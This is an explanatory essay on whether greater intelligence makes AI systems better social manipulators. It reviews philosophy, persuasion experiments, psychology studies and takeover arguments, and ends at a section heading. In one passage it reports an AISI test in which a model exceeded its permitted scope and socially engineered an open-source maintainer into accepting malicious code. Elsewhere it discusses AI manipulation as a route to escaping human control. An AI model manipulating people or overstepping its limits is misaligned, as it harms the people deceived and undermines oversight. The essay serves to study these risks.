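# Does greater intelligence improve social manipulation, and how much does a low success chance matter?

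## What manipulation is, and the argument about intelligence

Social manipulation is getting people to believe or do things by bypassing their judgement. Confidence tricksters depend on it, and so do some recruiters, politicians and salespeople. It matters in writing about artificial intelligence because a program that can only exchange text with people may still get them to share passwords, sign contracts or open doors. Some writers argue that a more intelligent AI system would understand people better and therefore manipulate them better, and that it would pose a severe risk even if most of its attempts failed. Others answer that manipulation is hard however intelligent the manipulator is.

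The dispute is partly about evidence and partly about definitions. People cite findings about honest argument as if they were about manipulation, and they sometimes assume that a system that can hold a million conversations must be good at each one.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion means intentionally changing what someone believes or does through communication. This includes honest argument, and Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, uses the word only for honest argument, in which a persuader gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or subverts a person's own judgement, for example by deceiving them, pressuring them or exploiting a weakness. Deception, which means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief, is a common means of manipulation, but people can also manipulate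 without lying, as a teenager does by nagging for a new phone.

Social engineering is manipulating a person into giving access, information or approval that an attacker needs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, found a case in its own testing in the summer of 2026. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes how a model working on a cyber security challenge went outside its permitted scope and used social engineering on the human maintainer of an open-source project to get malicious code accepted.

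Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with Irving, who has failed to persuade Tonya with reasons and turns to charm, exaggeration, guilt, nagging and a threat to sulk. Some definitions treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Taken literally, they fit subliminal advertising as people imagine it but exclude everything Irving does, since Tonya still deliberates. Definitions based on trickery account for Iago's lies to Othello but have trouble with nagging, while those based on pressure account for nagging but have trouble with lies. In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow combined the two, defining manipulation as influence that works either by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. This covers most cases but does not explain why both count as manipulation.

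Everyday selling shows the difference between a one-sided pitch and deception. Suppose an estate agent says only true things about a flat, praising the light, the new boiler and the short walk to the station, but doesn't mention the nightclub downstairs. A buyer who knows that agents praise what they sell, and who can come back on a Saturday night, can still judge the pitch. But if the agent offers viewings only on weekday mornings so that the buyer will conclude the flat is quiet, the agent is deceiving the buyer, and checking whether each sentence is true would not reveal it.

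A false deadline is an easier case. A seller who falsely says "The price goes up at midnight" misleads the buyer and rushes them into deciding without comparing prices. If the deadline is real, the same words give the buyer a reason they can check, though they may not welcome it.

Flattery is harder to classify. Insincere praise deceives the target about what the speaker thinks. Sincere praise just before a request involves no lie and hardly any pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists charm among Irving's tactics, but grants that it is hard to explain if manipulation is defined as trickery. People also dress up for job interviews to influence the interviewer by something other than reasons, and few would call that manipulation. Complimenting someone before asking to borrow a ladder seems similarly harmless, but complimenting a lonely bookkeeper for months before requesting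 a bank transfer exploits a weakness.

AI researchers use their own categories. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) separates deception and persuasion from "relationship-seeking", meaning output that encourages users to treat the system as a social partner, for instance by mirroring their emotions. Gausen adds that the three often occur together, as when a system lies to win someone over and then uses the rapport. How broadly a writer defines manipulation affects the answer to the larger question, because flattery and one-sided pitches succeed every day, while fraud and blackmail are a good deal harder.

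### What "intelligence" means in the argument

Intelligence here means the ability to work out how to reach a goal across many kinds of problems. Social skill is narrower and includes theory of mind, which is the ability to infer what other people believe, want and intend and to predict what they will do, as well as the tact and timing to use those insights. A person can be good at one and bad at the other, as when a brilliant mathematician has poor social skills. If the definition of intelligence included social skill, the claim that intelligent systems understand people would be true by definition and uninformative about AI.

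The two may still be connected indirectly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the influential book *Superintelligence* (2014), allows that AI systems might have very uneven skills. He also thinks that a system strong in AI research might build the social skills it lacked, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the book's sixth chapter.

Intelligence also differs from speed and from numbers. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, summarises Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, and it need not be faster. The argument about manipulation is mostly about quality. A fraud operation that finds more victims by sending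 more messages has gained from volume, and its messages may be no better than before. Speed is harder to separate from quality, because a system that can assemble a well-documented reply in seconds will look like a more skilful talker than a person who would have needed an afternoon.

### The argument in four premises

The case for worry is a chain:

1. Greater intelligence brings better models of people, that is, more accurate predictions of what they believe, want and will do.
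2. Better models of people make manipulation more effective.
3. The gain is large enough to overcome human resistance.
4. Even if each attempt seldom succeeds, the risk can be severe.

Predicting people is a problem, so general problem-solving ability should help with it, but it is less clear how much. People may be predictable only up to a point, and knowing a few facts about someone's debts or marriage may help more than any amount of intelligence applied to a stranger.

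Understanding people gives less influence over them than it seems to. Someone who knows that a colleague is afraid of losing her job knows what to threaten. But a doctor may predict with perfect accuracy that a patient will go on smoking and still be unable to change that, because understanding a person better helps in finding persuasive words only if such words exist.

Greater intelligence could measurably improve manipulation and still leave most people able to say no. The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised a general form of this doubt in a review of Bostrom's book, which *Superintelligence 8* quotes. Bostrom had reasoned that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis replied that much larger increases earlier in evolution had brought no such power. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to a human what an elephant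 is to a mouse. The elephant has a much bigger brain but no particular power over the mouse. Davis was writing about power of every kind, but his objection also applies to manipulation.

The premise about severity rests more on arithmetic than psychology. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so a small probability of something terrible can outweigh a large probability of something minor. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) describes the kind of harm people have in mind, in which an AI system that cannot yet act in the world by itself might convince humans to act on its behalf, and so weaken human control over AI.

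Given this arithmetic, the manipulator doesn't have to be a master, but an argument about intelligence still has to show that intelligence greatly raises the chance of success. Suppose an ordinary fraudster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of talking an engineer into handing over a login. If a far more intelligent system has a 1.1 in 1,000 chance, there is a risk, but intelligence has increased it by only a tenth. If the system's chance is 50 in 1,000, intelligence has made the risk fifty times as large. Pointing out that the harm would be very large doesn't show that the truth is something like the second case.

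Intelligence might also bring influence without manipulation. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to persuade someone is to find an action that is actually in their interests and show them the evidence. His example is Lyndon Johnson, who as Democratic leader in the US Senate treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades, gave senators the posts they wanted, and gained immense power although many of them disliked and distrusted him. An AI system could search for such bargains among far more people. Each person would gain from their own deal. They might prefer that the system not become so powerful, but by refusing they would lose the whole benefit and do almost nothing to stop everyone else from accepting.

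If Binder is right, some of the danger would remain even if people were proven to resist trickery. The online essay *levels of superpersuasion* raises a difficulty for this route too: the ability to give people what they want depends on more than the persuader's own qualities. Johnson, for example, had committee seats to give away.

### Where the argument comes from

The best-known early attempt to test the idea was a game that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, proposed in 2002. He was arguing with people who thought a dangerous AI would be harmless if it were sealed in a computer and people only talked to it. Some of them could not imagine anything it might say that would make them let it out. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI over a private text chat while the doubter played the gatekeeper, and to pay $10 if he failed. The gatekeeper had to keep talking for at least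 two hours but could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. Yudkowsky could not offer real money or favours, and neither player could reveal anything except the outcome. He played Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July, for a stake of $20, and both let him out. Three more games followed, against people who offered thousands of dollars. The online article *AI-box experiment* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he won the first of these, lost the next two and then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

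Five games are very few, and because of the secrecy rule, nobody outside them knows what happened. The gatekeepers may have met a brilliant argument, been tired, or decided that a surprising result would make people take AI risk more seriously. The games also don't compare levels of intelligence, since Yudkowsky was presumably as clever in the games he lost as in the games he won. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but they do count against the gatekeeper's certainty that no words could ever work.

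In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom made the worry more systematic by listing social manipulation as one of six "superpowers" that he thinks would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. The others are hacking, strategy, technology research, economic productivity and the ability to improve its own intelligence. An AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and steer people towards courses of action that serve its goals. As *Superintelligence 8* explains, Bostrom counts an ability as "super" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. His scenario therefore concerns a system far more persuasive than any human, and it gives little guidance on what a modest gain in intelligence would do.

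Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a different forecast in October 2023. Fox News reported that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it outdid humans in general intelligence. This forecast separates persuasion from general intelligence, though people often cite it in support of the four-premise argument. If Altman is right, dangerous persuasion could come from something other than general problem-solving ability. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an earlier essay, suggests one way this could happen, calling persuasion and manipulation a "natural, profitable, easy-to-train-for application" of AI models. A company could train a model specifically to persuade, as it might train one to play chess.

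Linch (2026) gives the fullest recent statement of the case in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, written for the research organisation Forethought. Linch argues that AI persuasion is already within the human range, can go well beyond the best humans, and is reasonably likely to do so soon. In Linch's view, many of the most likely routes to an early AI takeover rely heavily on superhuman manipulation. Even without a takeover, such manipulation could spread false beliefs or lock people into preferences they would not have reached by better reflection. Linch concludes that people should do much more to counter it.

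Linch uses "persuasion" very broadly. It takes in lies, true but misleading claims, and changes to what people expect of one another, as when each general comes to believe that the others will back a coup. It leaves out crude force, such as a robot pointing a gun, and simple payment. Within that range Linch sets out four rough tiers:

| Tier | What it means |
|---|---|
| Median human | An ordinary person |
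| Median professional | A typical salesperson making sales, or a typical diplomat negotiating |
| Peak human | Bill Clinton in face-to-face politics, Henry Kissinger or Zhou Enlai in diplomacy |
| Superhuman | Meaningfully better than the peak tier on several important dimensions |

The top tier doesn't require hypnosis or a secret phrase that hijacks the brain. Linch's bar is far lower than Bostrom's, since outdoing Clinton at politics is a much smaller feat than outdoing the rest of civilisation combined. Two people who agree on the facts can therefore differ on whether "superhuman" manipulation is near, because they mean different things by the word. A single scale can also mislead, because a system may be at different levels for different tasks. Linch places current systems within the human range but rates them higher in laboratory conversations than in the world at large. In a note on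 the article, Linch writes that superhuman persuasion now seems somewhat less likely to arrive before AI research is fully automated, given recent evidence that AI is speeding up that research.

### How experiments measure persuasion

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from randomised experiments. Researchers ask participants to rate from 0 to 100 how much they agree with a statement, such as that the government should build more nuclear power stations. The researchers then randomly assign some participants to talk with an AI system instructed to change their minds, and others to have a control conversation on an unrelated subject. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again.

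Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the AI's results do not depend on who chose to talk to it. The control conversation accounts for the drift in ratings that occurs when people answer the same question twice. Suppose both groups begin at an average of 46. The group that heard the AI's case ends at 58, and the control group ends at 48. The first group rose 12 points, but it would have risen 2 points anyway, so the persuasive effect is 10 points.

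Researchers can test persuasion more cheaply by having one AI system persuade another that plays a user, or by having experts grade the arguments. Gausen still regards randomised trials with real people as the gold standard, because influence depends on the listener and the setting as well as the text. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes three experiments with over 76,000 participants, 19 models and more than 700 political issues. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) collected 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people to compare AI systems with human persuaders. They preregistered all four of their experiments, recording their plans beforehand so that they could not search for a flattering result afterwards.

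In the AISI research, the average shift is typically around 10 points. Simon compares it to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer, chatting with the barman, and leaving lukewarm about beer but still preferring white wine. Researchers often report such shifts in percentage points, which are easy to misread because "10 percentage points" sounds like one person in ten. Suppose ten people hear a pitch, and each will do what the persuader asks only if their final rating is above 70. Nobody starts above 70, and the control group's ratings don't change.

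| What happens to the ten ratings | Average shift | People who do as asked |
|---|---|---|
| All ten go from 40 to 50 | 10 points | 0 |
| Nine stay at 40, one goes from 0 to 100 | 10 points | 1 |
| All ten go from 65 to 75 | 10 points | 10 |

The same average shift in people's views is compatible with a success rate of 0%, 10% or 100%, depending on their starting views, how much the shift varied between people, and how convinced they had to be before acting. The level of conviction needed is low for signing a petition and presumably very high for making a bank transfer.

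Some experiments avoid the problem by counting actions. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) describes a study of 14,779 UK adults in which one conversation of about ten minutes with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition from about 21% to about 40%, or roughly 19 extra signers in every hundred people. The effect is smaller than the success rate because about 21 of the 40 who signed would have done so anyway. The two are equal only for requests that nobody grants unprompted, such as giving a stranger a work password, and a free signature on a petition is a poor guide to how often people would do that.

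## Are more intelligent people better manipulators?

Primate researchers have long linked intelligence with manipulation. In 1976 the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey pointed out that apes can solve laboratory problems much harder than any they seem to face when looking for food. He suggested that the hard problems in an ape's life come from dealing with other apes, which have their own plans and react to what it does, like opponents in chess. According to this "social intelligence hypothesis", primates became intelligent partly to compete with one another. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten renamed the idea in their 1988 collection *Machiavellian Intelligence*. In one case they made famous, a young baboon came across an adult female digging up a root and screamed as if she had attacked him. His mother chased the female away, and he ate the root.

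If the hypothesis is right, species with complicated social lives should have bigger brains. In 1992 Robin Dunbar reported that primates with a relatively large neocortex, the outer part of the brain, which is heavily involved in reasoning, live in larger groups. Byrne and Nadia Corp found in 2004 that primatologists had recorded more deception in species with a larger neocortex, even after allowing for how long people had watched each one. But Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species in 2017 and found that diet predicted brain size better than social life did, with fruit-eaters having bigger brains than leaf-eaters. Orangutans also fit the hypothesis poorly, since they are very clever but spend much of their time alone.

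Even if social competition did produce intelligence, greater intelligence does not necessarily make tricks more successful. A baboon that is good at tricking others lives among baboons that are good at spotting tricks, so if they all became more intelligent, the success rate could stay the same. An AI system would have an easier time if it improved while its human targets stayed the same.

### Are manipulative people especially clever?

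Psychologists who study manipulative people often use three personality traits called the dark triad. Machiavellians are cold, calculating and untroubled by moral rules. Narcissists feel superior and want to dominate, and psychopaths combine superficial charm with a lack of remorse. If intelligence drew people towards manipulation, these traits would probably be more common among intelligent people.

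Researchers usually test this with correlations. A correlation is 1 if two measures rise together in perfect step, −1 if one falls steadily as the other rises, and 0 if there is no such pattern. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013) pooled 48 samples containing 10,313 people to test two opposite ideas. One, the "evil genius" idea, was that intelligence makes it easier to get away with exploiting people. The other was that less intelligent people turn to manipulation because they can't get ahead by more respectable means. The average correlations between intelligence and the three Dark Triad traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy) ran from −0.05 to 0.03, which supports neither idea.

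Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, found much the same result across 143 studies, this time including prisoners. Intelligence had a correlation of about 0.02 with both Machiavellianism and narcissism, and −0.08 with psychopathy. The negative correlation comes from the impulsive and criminal side of psychopathy. Superficial charm and a sense of grandeur, the psychopathic traits most relevant to manipulation, were unrelated to intelligence. Single studies sometimes disagree. PsyPost reported on one by Christopher Kowalski and colleagues that found preliminary evidence of a link between Machiavellianism and fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, but chance alone would produce about one positive result among so many studies.

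These studies can't show that intelligence doesn't help with manipulation, because dark triad scales mostly measure how willing people are to manipulate others, not how good they are at it. Michels points out that researchers have often assumed, on little evidence, that the willing are also able. But people can lie and bully constantly and be bad at it, and clever people might be no keener on manipulation than anyone else but much better at it when they try. O'Boyle and colleagues also warn that manipulative people may shade their answers to look good when asked to describe themselves, and the most skilful would presumably do this best.

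The limited evidence on outcomes doesn't suggest that people with dark personalities are especially good at getting their way. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012), an earlier review of 245 samples, found that people high in Machiavellianism or psychopathy tended to do their jobs worse. Job performance is at best a rough measure of manipulative skill, though a very skilled manipulator should get some benefit from that skill at work.

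Emotional intelligence, the ability to recognise, understand and manage feelings, looks more relevant to manipulation than puzzle-solving does. *Emotional intelligence, Machiavellianism and emotional manipulation* (Austin, Farrelly and colleagues, 2007) found that Machiavellians, who are inclined to manipulate others, had lower emotional intelligence, both by their own account and on tests with scored answers. They also reported manipulating other people's emotions more, on a questionnaire the researchers built.

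Other work suggests that how people use emotional skill depends on their other traits. *Is there a "dark intelligence"?* (Nagler and colleagues, 2014) found, in a sample of 594 people, that the link between emotional intelligence and emotional manipulation varied with how narcissistic or psychopathic someone was. *The dark side of emotional intelligence* (Hyde, Grieve and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 765 employees and found that emotional intelligence was associated with insincere manipulation at work among women but not among men. This study also measured willingness to manipulate and did not check whether the manipulation worked on colleagues.

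### Tests of skill

A better test is to have people try to deceive someone and see whether they succeed. Sarzyńska-Wawer, Hanusz and colleagues (2023) did this with 400 Polish adults in *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?* They picked two controversial topics, such as compulsory vaccination, on which each participant had a clear view. Participants argued for their real opinion and then for the opposite, speaking without preparation on one topic and writing on the other. They spent at least two minutes on each spoken statement and at least five on each written one. Three people then read each written statement or transcript and judged whether the participant meant it. Participants also took tests of working memory, verbal fluency, task switching and fluid intelligence. In the fluid intelligence test, they had to find the missing piece of a pattern.

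Only fluid intelligence made a difference, and only to spoken lies. It accounted for about 3% of the variation in how believable they were, a correlation of roughly 0.17. If both abilities are normally distributed, someone with above-average fluid intelligence has about a 56% chance of being above average at lying aloud, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

For written lies, intelligence made no detectable difference. Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues think this is because writers had time to plan and edit. Written lies were also more believable than spoken ones overall, so a few minutes' preparation may have given everyone some of the advantage that quick thinking gave more intelligent people when they lied aloud. The result matters for AI because a system that deceives people by email would be telling written lies. However, the experiment was undemanding, because the judges had nothing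 to lose by believing a lie and the liars did not have to answer questions.

Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments. In one, 55 people each told three stories about their lives, one of them invented, and the more intelligent participants were no better at hiding which was false. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. In the other, more intelligent people were better at faking answers to a personality questionnaire to match what an employer wanted. This kind of deception has a practical use, but it only involves filling in a form, which can't become suspicious the way a person can.

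Selling is a more realistic test, because the customer can walk away. It isn't the same as manipulation, since many salespeople succeed by being helpful, but a general gift for influencing people ought to show up in the sales figures. Vinchur and colleagues (1998), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Predictors of Job Performance for Salespeople*, compared what predicts a supervisor's opinion of a salesperson with what predicts actual sales:

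| Characteristic | Correlation with supervisors' ratings | Correlation with actual sales |
|---|---|---|
| General cognitive ability | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Age | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Potency (a forceful, energetic kind of extraversion) | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Drive to achieve | 0.25 | 0.41 |

By the same bell-curve calculation, a salesperson of above-average intelligence has a 63% chance of getting above-average ratings from supervisors, but only a 51% chance of making above-average sales. Ambition predicts sales much better than intelligence does.

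Bosses rate clever salespeople highly even though they hardly sell more. The bosses may be giving credit for useful work that sales figures leave out, like training new staff or keeping accurate records. Sales also depend on luck and on who gets the best territory, which would hide some of the benefit of intelligence. Another possibility is that intelligence does help people influence others, and that these salespeople are influencing their bosses. The correlations can't separate these explanations. The correlation with ratings is unusually high, in any case. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, which pooled 153 samples from this century and covered jobs in general, found an average correlation of only 0.16 before statistical corrections.

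An average near zero can also hide two strong effects that cancel out. *When intelligence is (Dys)functional for achieving sales performance* reports that, in two samples of salespeople, the value of intelligence depended on social competence. Highly intelligent people sold the most if they had good social skills and the least if they had poor ones, less even than unintelligent people with poor social skills. Perhaps a clever seller who can't read a customer goes on explaining the product long after the customer has lost interest. If the result holds generally, raising intelligence without raising social skill could make a persuader worse.

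### How children learn to lie and persuade

Studies of children come closer to the mechanism that the argument about AI relies on, in which intelligence helps people understand other minds and they use that understanding to get their way. The first step has decent support. In *Cognitive skills, strategic sophistication, and life outcomes*, Fe, Gill and Prowse (2018) had more than 700 children play games in which the best move depends on what the opponent will do. In a well-known game of this kind, everyone chooses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If you expect the others to choose at random, they will average about 50, so your best choice is 33. If you expect them to have worked that out, your best choice is 22. Fe and colleagues found that general cognitive ability and theory of mind each predicted how many such steps a child took. Older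 children also changed their play when they learned how able their opponent was.

An unusually direct experiment tested the second step, from understanding minds to deceiving them. Ding and colleagues (2015), in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, worked with three-year-olds who did not yet lie. The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* describes how the researchers selected these children. Each child hid a sweet under one of two cups while the researcher's eyes were closed. The researcher then asked where it was and looked wherever the child pointed, so the child could keep the sweet only by pointing to the wrong cup. The researchers selected 42 children who told the truth all ten times.

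Over six sessions, one randomly chosen group of children learned about false beliefs, for example that a pencil box might contain something other than pencils, and that someone who hadn't looked inside would still expect pencils. The other group did exercises about quantities. When the children played the hiding game again, those who had learned about beliefs were more likely to lie, and they still were a month later. Because the children were assigned to groups at random, the result can't be due to some other difference between them, such as cleverer children being both better at working out what others believe and quicker to lie.

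Studies that follow children without training them have had mixed results. Wang, Gao and Shao (2024), in *Earlier false belief understanding predicts later lie-telling behavior in preschool children*, tested 104 children three times over eight months. Children who understood false beliefs earlier went on to lie more, but early lying did not predict later understanding. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, followed 97 slightly younger children and found that understanding false beliefs did not predict later lying. Understanding that people want different things, and that they know only what they have had a chance to find out, did predict it. Wang and colleagues note that reviews of the whole field find a real but small link between theory of mind and lying.

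Theory-of-mind training also makes older children more likely to tell polite lies, for a while. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, gave 66 nine- and ten-year-olds a disappointing present and asked whether they liked it. The first time, all of them admitted they were disappointed. After four weekly lessons about what characters in stories think and feel, children were more likely to tell a polite lie than classmates who had studied stories about physical events. Six months later the difference had gone.

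The adult in the hiding game always believed the child, so even the clumsiest lie won a sweet. The experiment therefore shows when children begin to use deception, but not how good they are at it. It also compares children who barely understand that other people can be wrong with children who have just learned it, a stage nearly every adult passed long ago. Manipulation may require an understanding of false beliefs, but improving that understanding further may not make an adult a better manipulator.

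Work on children's persuasion has a related weakness. In *Persuasion ability in children from 6 to 12 years old* (2022), Barajas, Linero and Alarcón asked 143 children to imagine a friend's birthday party with one slice of cake left. Each child had to persuade the friend's mother, played by the experimenter, to hand it over, and the experimenter kept asking for another argument. Children earned more points for arguments that took account of somebody else, so pointing out that the mother would have to bin the slice if nobody wanted it scored higher than "I am very hungry". Children who were better at understanding emotions got higher scores. Skill at working out what people believe did not predict the scores once the researchers controlled for emotional understanding.

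Barajas and colleagues also review similar work, including that of Candida Peterson, Virginia Slaughter and Henry Wellman (2018), who found that children who understood hidden emotions produced a wider variety of arguments. But researchers give points for arguments that consider the listener's mind, which partly guarantees that children who are good at considering minds score higher. The scores also don't measure whether the arguments work, since the experimenter with the imaginary cake never decides whether to give it away. An adult might well yield to the child who says "please" eleven times.

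### Beyond the human range

A reasonable reply in defence of the argument about AI is that people are all much alike in intelligence, and a future AI system might be far more intelligent than any of them. In a class of eight-year-olds, a few months' difference in age is a poor guide to who reads best, but across a whole school the older children plainly read better. Statisticians call this range restriction. When everyone in a sample has a similar score on one measure, its correlation with anything else tends to shrink. Michels may have found an example. In seven datasets on psychopathy and intelligence, the correlations were mostly around −0.1, but when Michels combined all 966 people the correlation was −0.32. Range restriction would explain the jump, but so might other differences between the samples. Another team corrected for range restriction and found that it hardly changed their results.

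A weak correlation can also add up to a large gain when the difference in intelligence is large. If the relationship is linear, the expected gain is the correlation multiplied by the difference in intelligence, with both the gain and the difference measured in standard deviations. One standard deviation is 15 IQ points, so a salesperson with an IQ of 250 would be 10 standard deviations above average. At the correlation of 0.04 between intelligence and sales, this person should be 0.4 standard deviations above average at selling, or better than about 66% of salespeople. At the correlation of 0.17 for spoken lies, they should be a better liar than about 96% of people, but millions of people already lie that well. Under this linear relationship, it would take a far larger difference in intelligence to produce a manipulator beyond anything humans have met.

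The line may not be straight, and an IQ of 250 has no clear meaning, because IQ scores rank people against other people. In noughts and crosses, a bright child can learn never to lose, and a supercomputer can do no better against a careful opponent. In chess, the best humans are far below the limit, and programs now beat all of them. Critics who say persuasion has a low skill ceiling are in effect saying that it is like noughts and crosses. Studies of ordinary people can't settle this, because manipulation skill could start or stop improving with intelligence above the human range.

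The reply about range therefore weakens the human evidence against the argument without supplying any evidence for it. It also weakens some of the existing evidence for the argument, because if ordinary salespeople are a poor guide to a superintelligent AI, so are brilliant swindlers and Lyndon Johnson. The comparison between primate species does cover a wide range of intelligence, and the species with larger brains deceive more often. But all of those species are less intelligent than humans, and they were deceiving their own kind.

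An AI system's skills may also be more uneven than a person's. Unlike a machine, someone with a very high IQ has grown up among other people and had years of practice at getting on with them. Researchers therefore have to measure social understanding in AI systems directly, as they have begun to do with tests of theory of mind.

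## Does reading a person better make influence more effective?

The second premise of the argument is that better models of people make manipulation more effective. An accurate picture of someone does nothing by itself, though. The manipulator has to get from the picture to the right words, and that takes several steps. Suppose Tom phones Maria to persuade her to change her broadband supplier:

1. He picks up signals. Maria sighs and mentions the last time she switched.
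2. He infers her beliefs and motives. He decides that she is afraid of losing her connection and doesn't much mind about the price.
3. He predicts how she would respond to each thing he might say. A discount would leave her cold, but a promise of no interruption might interest her.
4. He chooses a message, and makes the promise.
5. He updates on her reply. Maria asks who pays if it goes wrong, so perhaps money matters after all.

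Greater intelligence could help at any of these steps, but a mistake at one can waste good work at the others.

People can miss useful signals. *RogueAI* (2026) describes a public game in Italy in which people questioned AI agents that might be deceiving them. Over 415 sessions, the players' accuracy was 56.6%. The deceptive agent gave shorter, vaguer and less helpful answers, but players failed to exploit the pattern. A manipulator with few signals can also seek more, and may learn more by asking questions than by thinking harder about the signals already available. King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) describes an experiment in which chatbots designed to extract personal information got users to reveal up to 12.5 times more of it.

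The inference may be wrong because the same signal has several possible causes, and Maria may just be tired. People constantly judge whether others are lying, and they are poor at it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) puts their accuracy at about 54%, and says this is partly because people tend to assume others are telling the truth.

Predicting how someone will react is harder still, since two people with the same fear may react differently to the same promise. In Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, participants reported their opinion after every message from an AI persuader, GPT-5. About half barely changed their opinion. The rest changed it a lot early on, then drifted part of the way back. The researchers also had language models play the listener, and another model graded how human the changes of opinion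 looked. Real people scored 80 out of 100, and an ordinary simulated listener scored about 65. A naive persuader also swayed the simulated listener too easily, so an AI system that rehearsed on it would learn to rely on weak arguments. A simulator that explicitly tracked related beliefs scored 81, which suggests that the poor predictions are partly due to the simulator's design.

People can fail to use even an accurate reading of someone. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether statements were deceptive with help from an accurate AI lie detector. Given a random lie and a random true statement, the detector alone rated the lie as more suspicious 90% of the time, while the people it advised did so only 76% of the time. They were trying to spot lies rather than persuade anyone, but a salesman who distrusts a good hunch about a customer makes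 the same mistake.

Finally, people's replies can be misleading. Maria may say "that sounds interesting" because she is polite and wants to get off the phone. A persuader who stopped listening when people agreed most would also misread those who moved early and then drifted back.

### Two reasons for the same refusal

Suppose a fraudster pretends to be a company's regular supplier and asks Daniel, an accounts clerk, to send the next payment to a new bank account. Daniel answers that he is too busy this week.

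In one version of the story, reading Daniel correctly changes the outcome. He says he is busy, but he doubts the email and finds it awkward to say so to a supplier he has known for years. A fraudster who guesses this sends a convincing letter confirming the change, and Daniel pays. If the fraudster had believed the excuse and asked again a week later, Daniel would still have had his doubts.

In the other version, Daniel believes every word of the email. He is stalling because the payment system will not accept a new account until a colleague has phoned the supplier on the number already on file, and he doesn't want to explain the company's rules. The fraudster could know all this and still get nothing, because Daniel can't make the payment however much he wants to help. Knowing it would let the fraudster stop wasting time on Daniel and look for a company without that rule, but it wouldn't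 make Daniel any easier to manipulate.

So a better reading helps only if the right message works much better than the wrong one. Suppose each target has one of two reasons for refusing, and the fraudster has one message to suit each. If the right message succeeds with probability *r*, the wrong one with probability *w*, and the fraudster guesses the reason correctly a fraction *a* of the time, then

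success rate = *w* + *a*(*r* − *w*).

If *r* and *w* are nearly equal, it hardly matters how good the guesses are. If both are near zero, as with Daniel's payment system, nothing the fraudster learns will help.

### Guessing what people conceal

AISI tested the inference step by itself with a guessing game. Humans and AI models read conversations, 5,060 in total, and tried to infer a personal detail that someone was concealing. Humans were right 53% of the time, and the best frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) about 57%. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, reached up to 74% after fine-tuning, which is extra training on a narrow task.

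The last figure shows that the conversations contained a good deal of information that both people and the frontier models missed, and that finding it didn't depend mainly on general capability. Open-weight models are usually less capable than frontier models, but with the right training they beat them by 17 percentage points, while the frontier models beat ordinary people by only 4. This counts against a simple version of the first premise, that a system that gets better at everything automatically gets better at reading people.

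If skill at reading people comes mostly from specific training, that isn't especially reassuring, because a system could then be dangerously good at it without being superintelligent. Somebody with a modest model and several thousand labelled examples might build one, and collecting examples is a more ordinary task than inventing a new kind of mind. A very capable system might also arrange such training for itself.

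The skill behind the 74% may not carry over to a phone call with Maria, because a fine-tuned model may learn how people behave in this particular game, such as the phrases they tend to use when hiding this kind of detail. The comparison with humans is also a little unfair, because the models had practised. People who played a few hundred rounds and saw the answers would probably improve too.

AISI's game measures inference, not influence, because nobody in it had to change anyone's mind. The formula shows roughly how much the difference could matter. The success rates for the messages below are invented, but the first three accuracies come from the game.

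| How often the guess is right | Success if the right message works 10% of the time and the wrong one 2% | Success if the right message works 10% of the time and the wrong one 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 53% (humans) | 6.2% | 9.5% |
| 57% (best frontier models) | 6.6% | 9.6% |
| 74% (best fine-tuned models) | 7.9% | 9.7% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

In the middle column, improving from human accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models raises the success rate by about a quarter, which would be useful to a fraud gang. In the right-hand column, the same improvement makes almost no difference. Even reading a person perfectly can't raise the success rate above that of the best available message.

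### Persuading a bot that cannot be charmed

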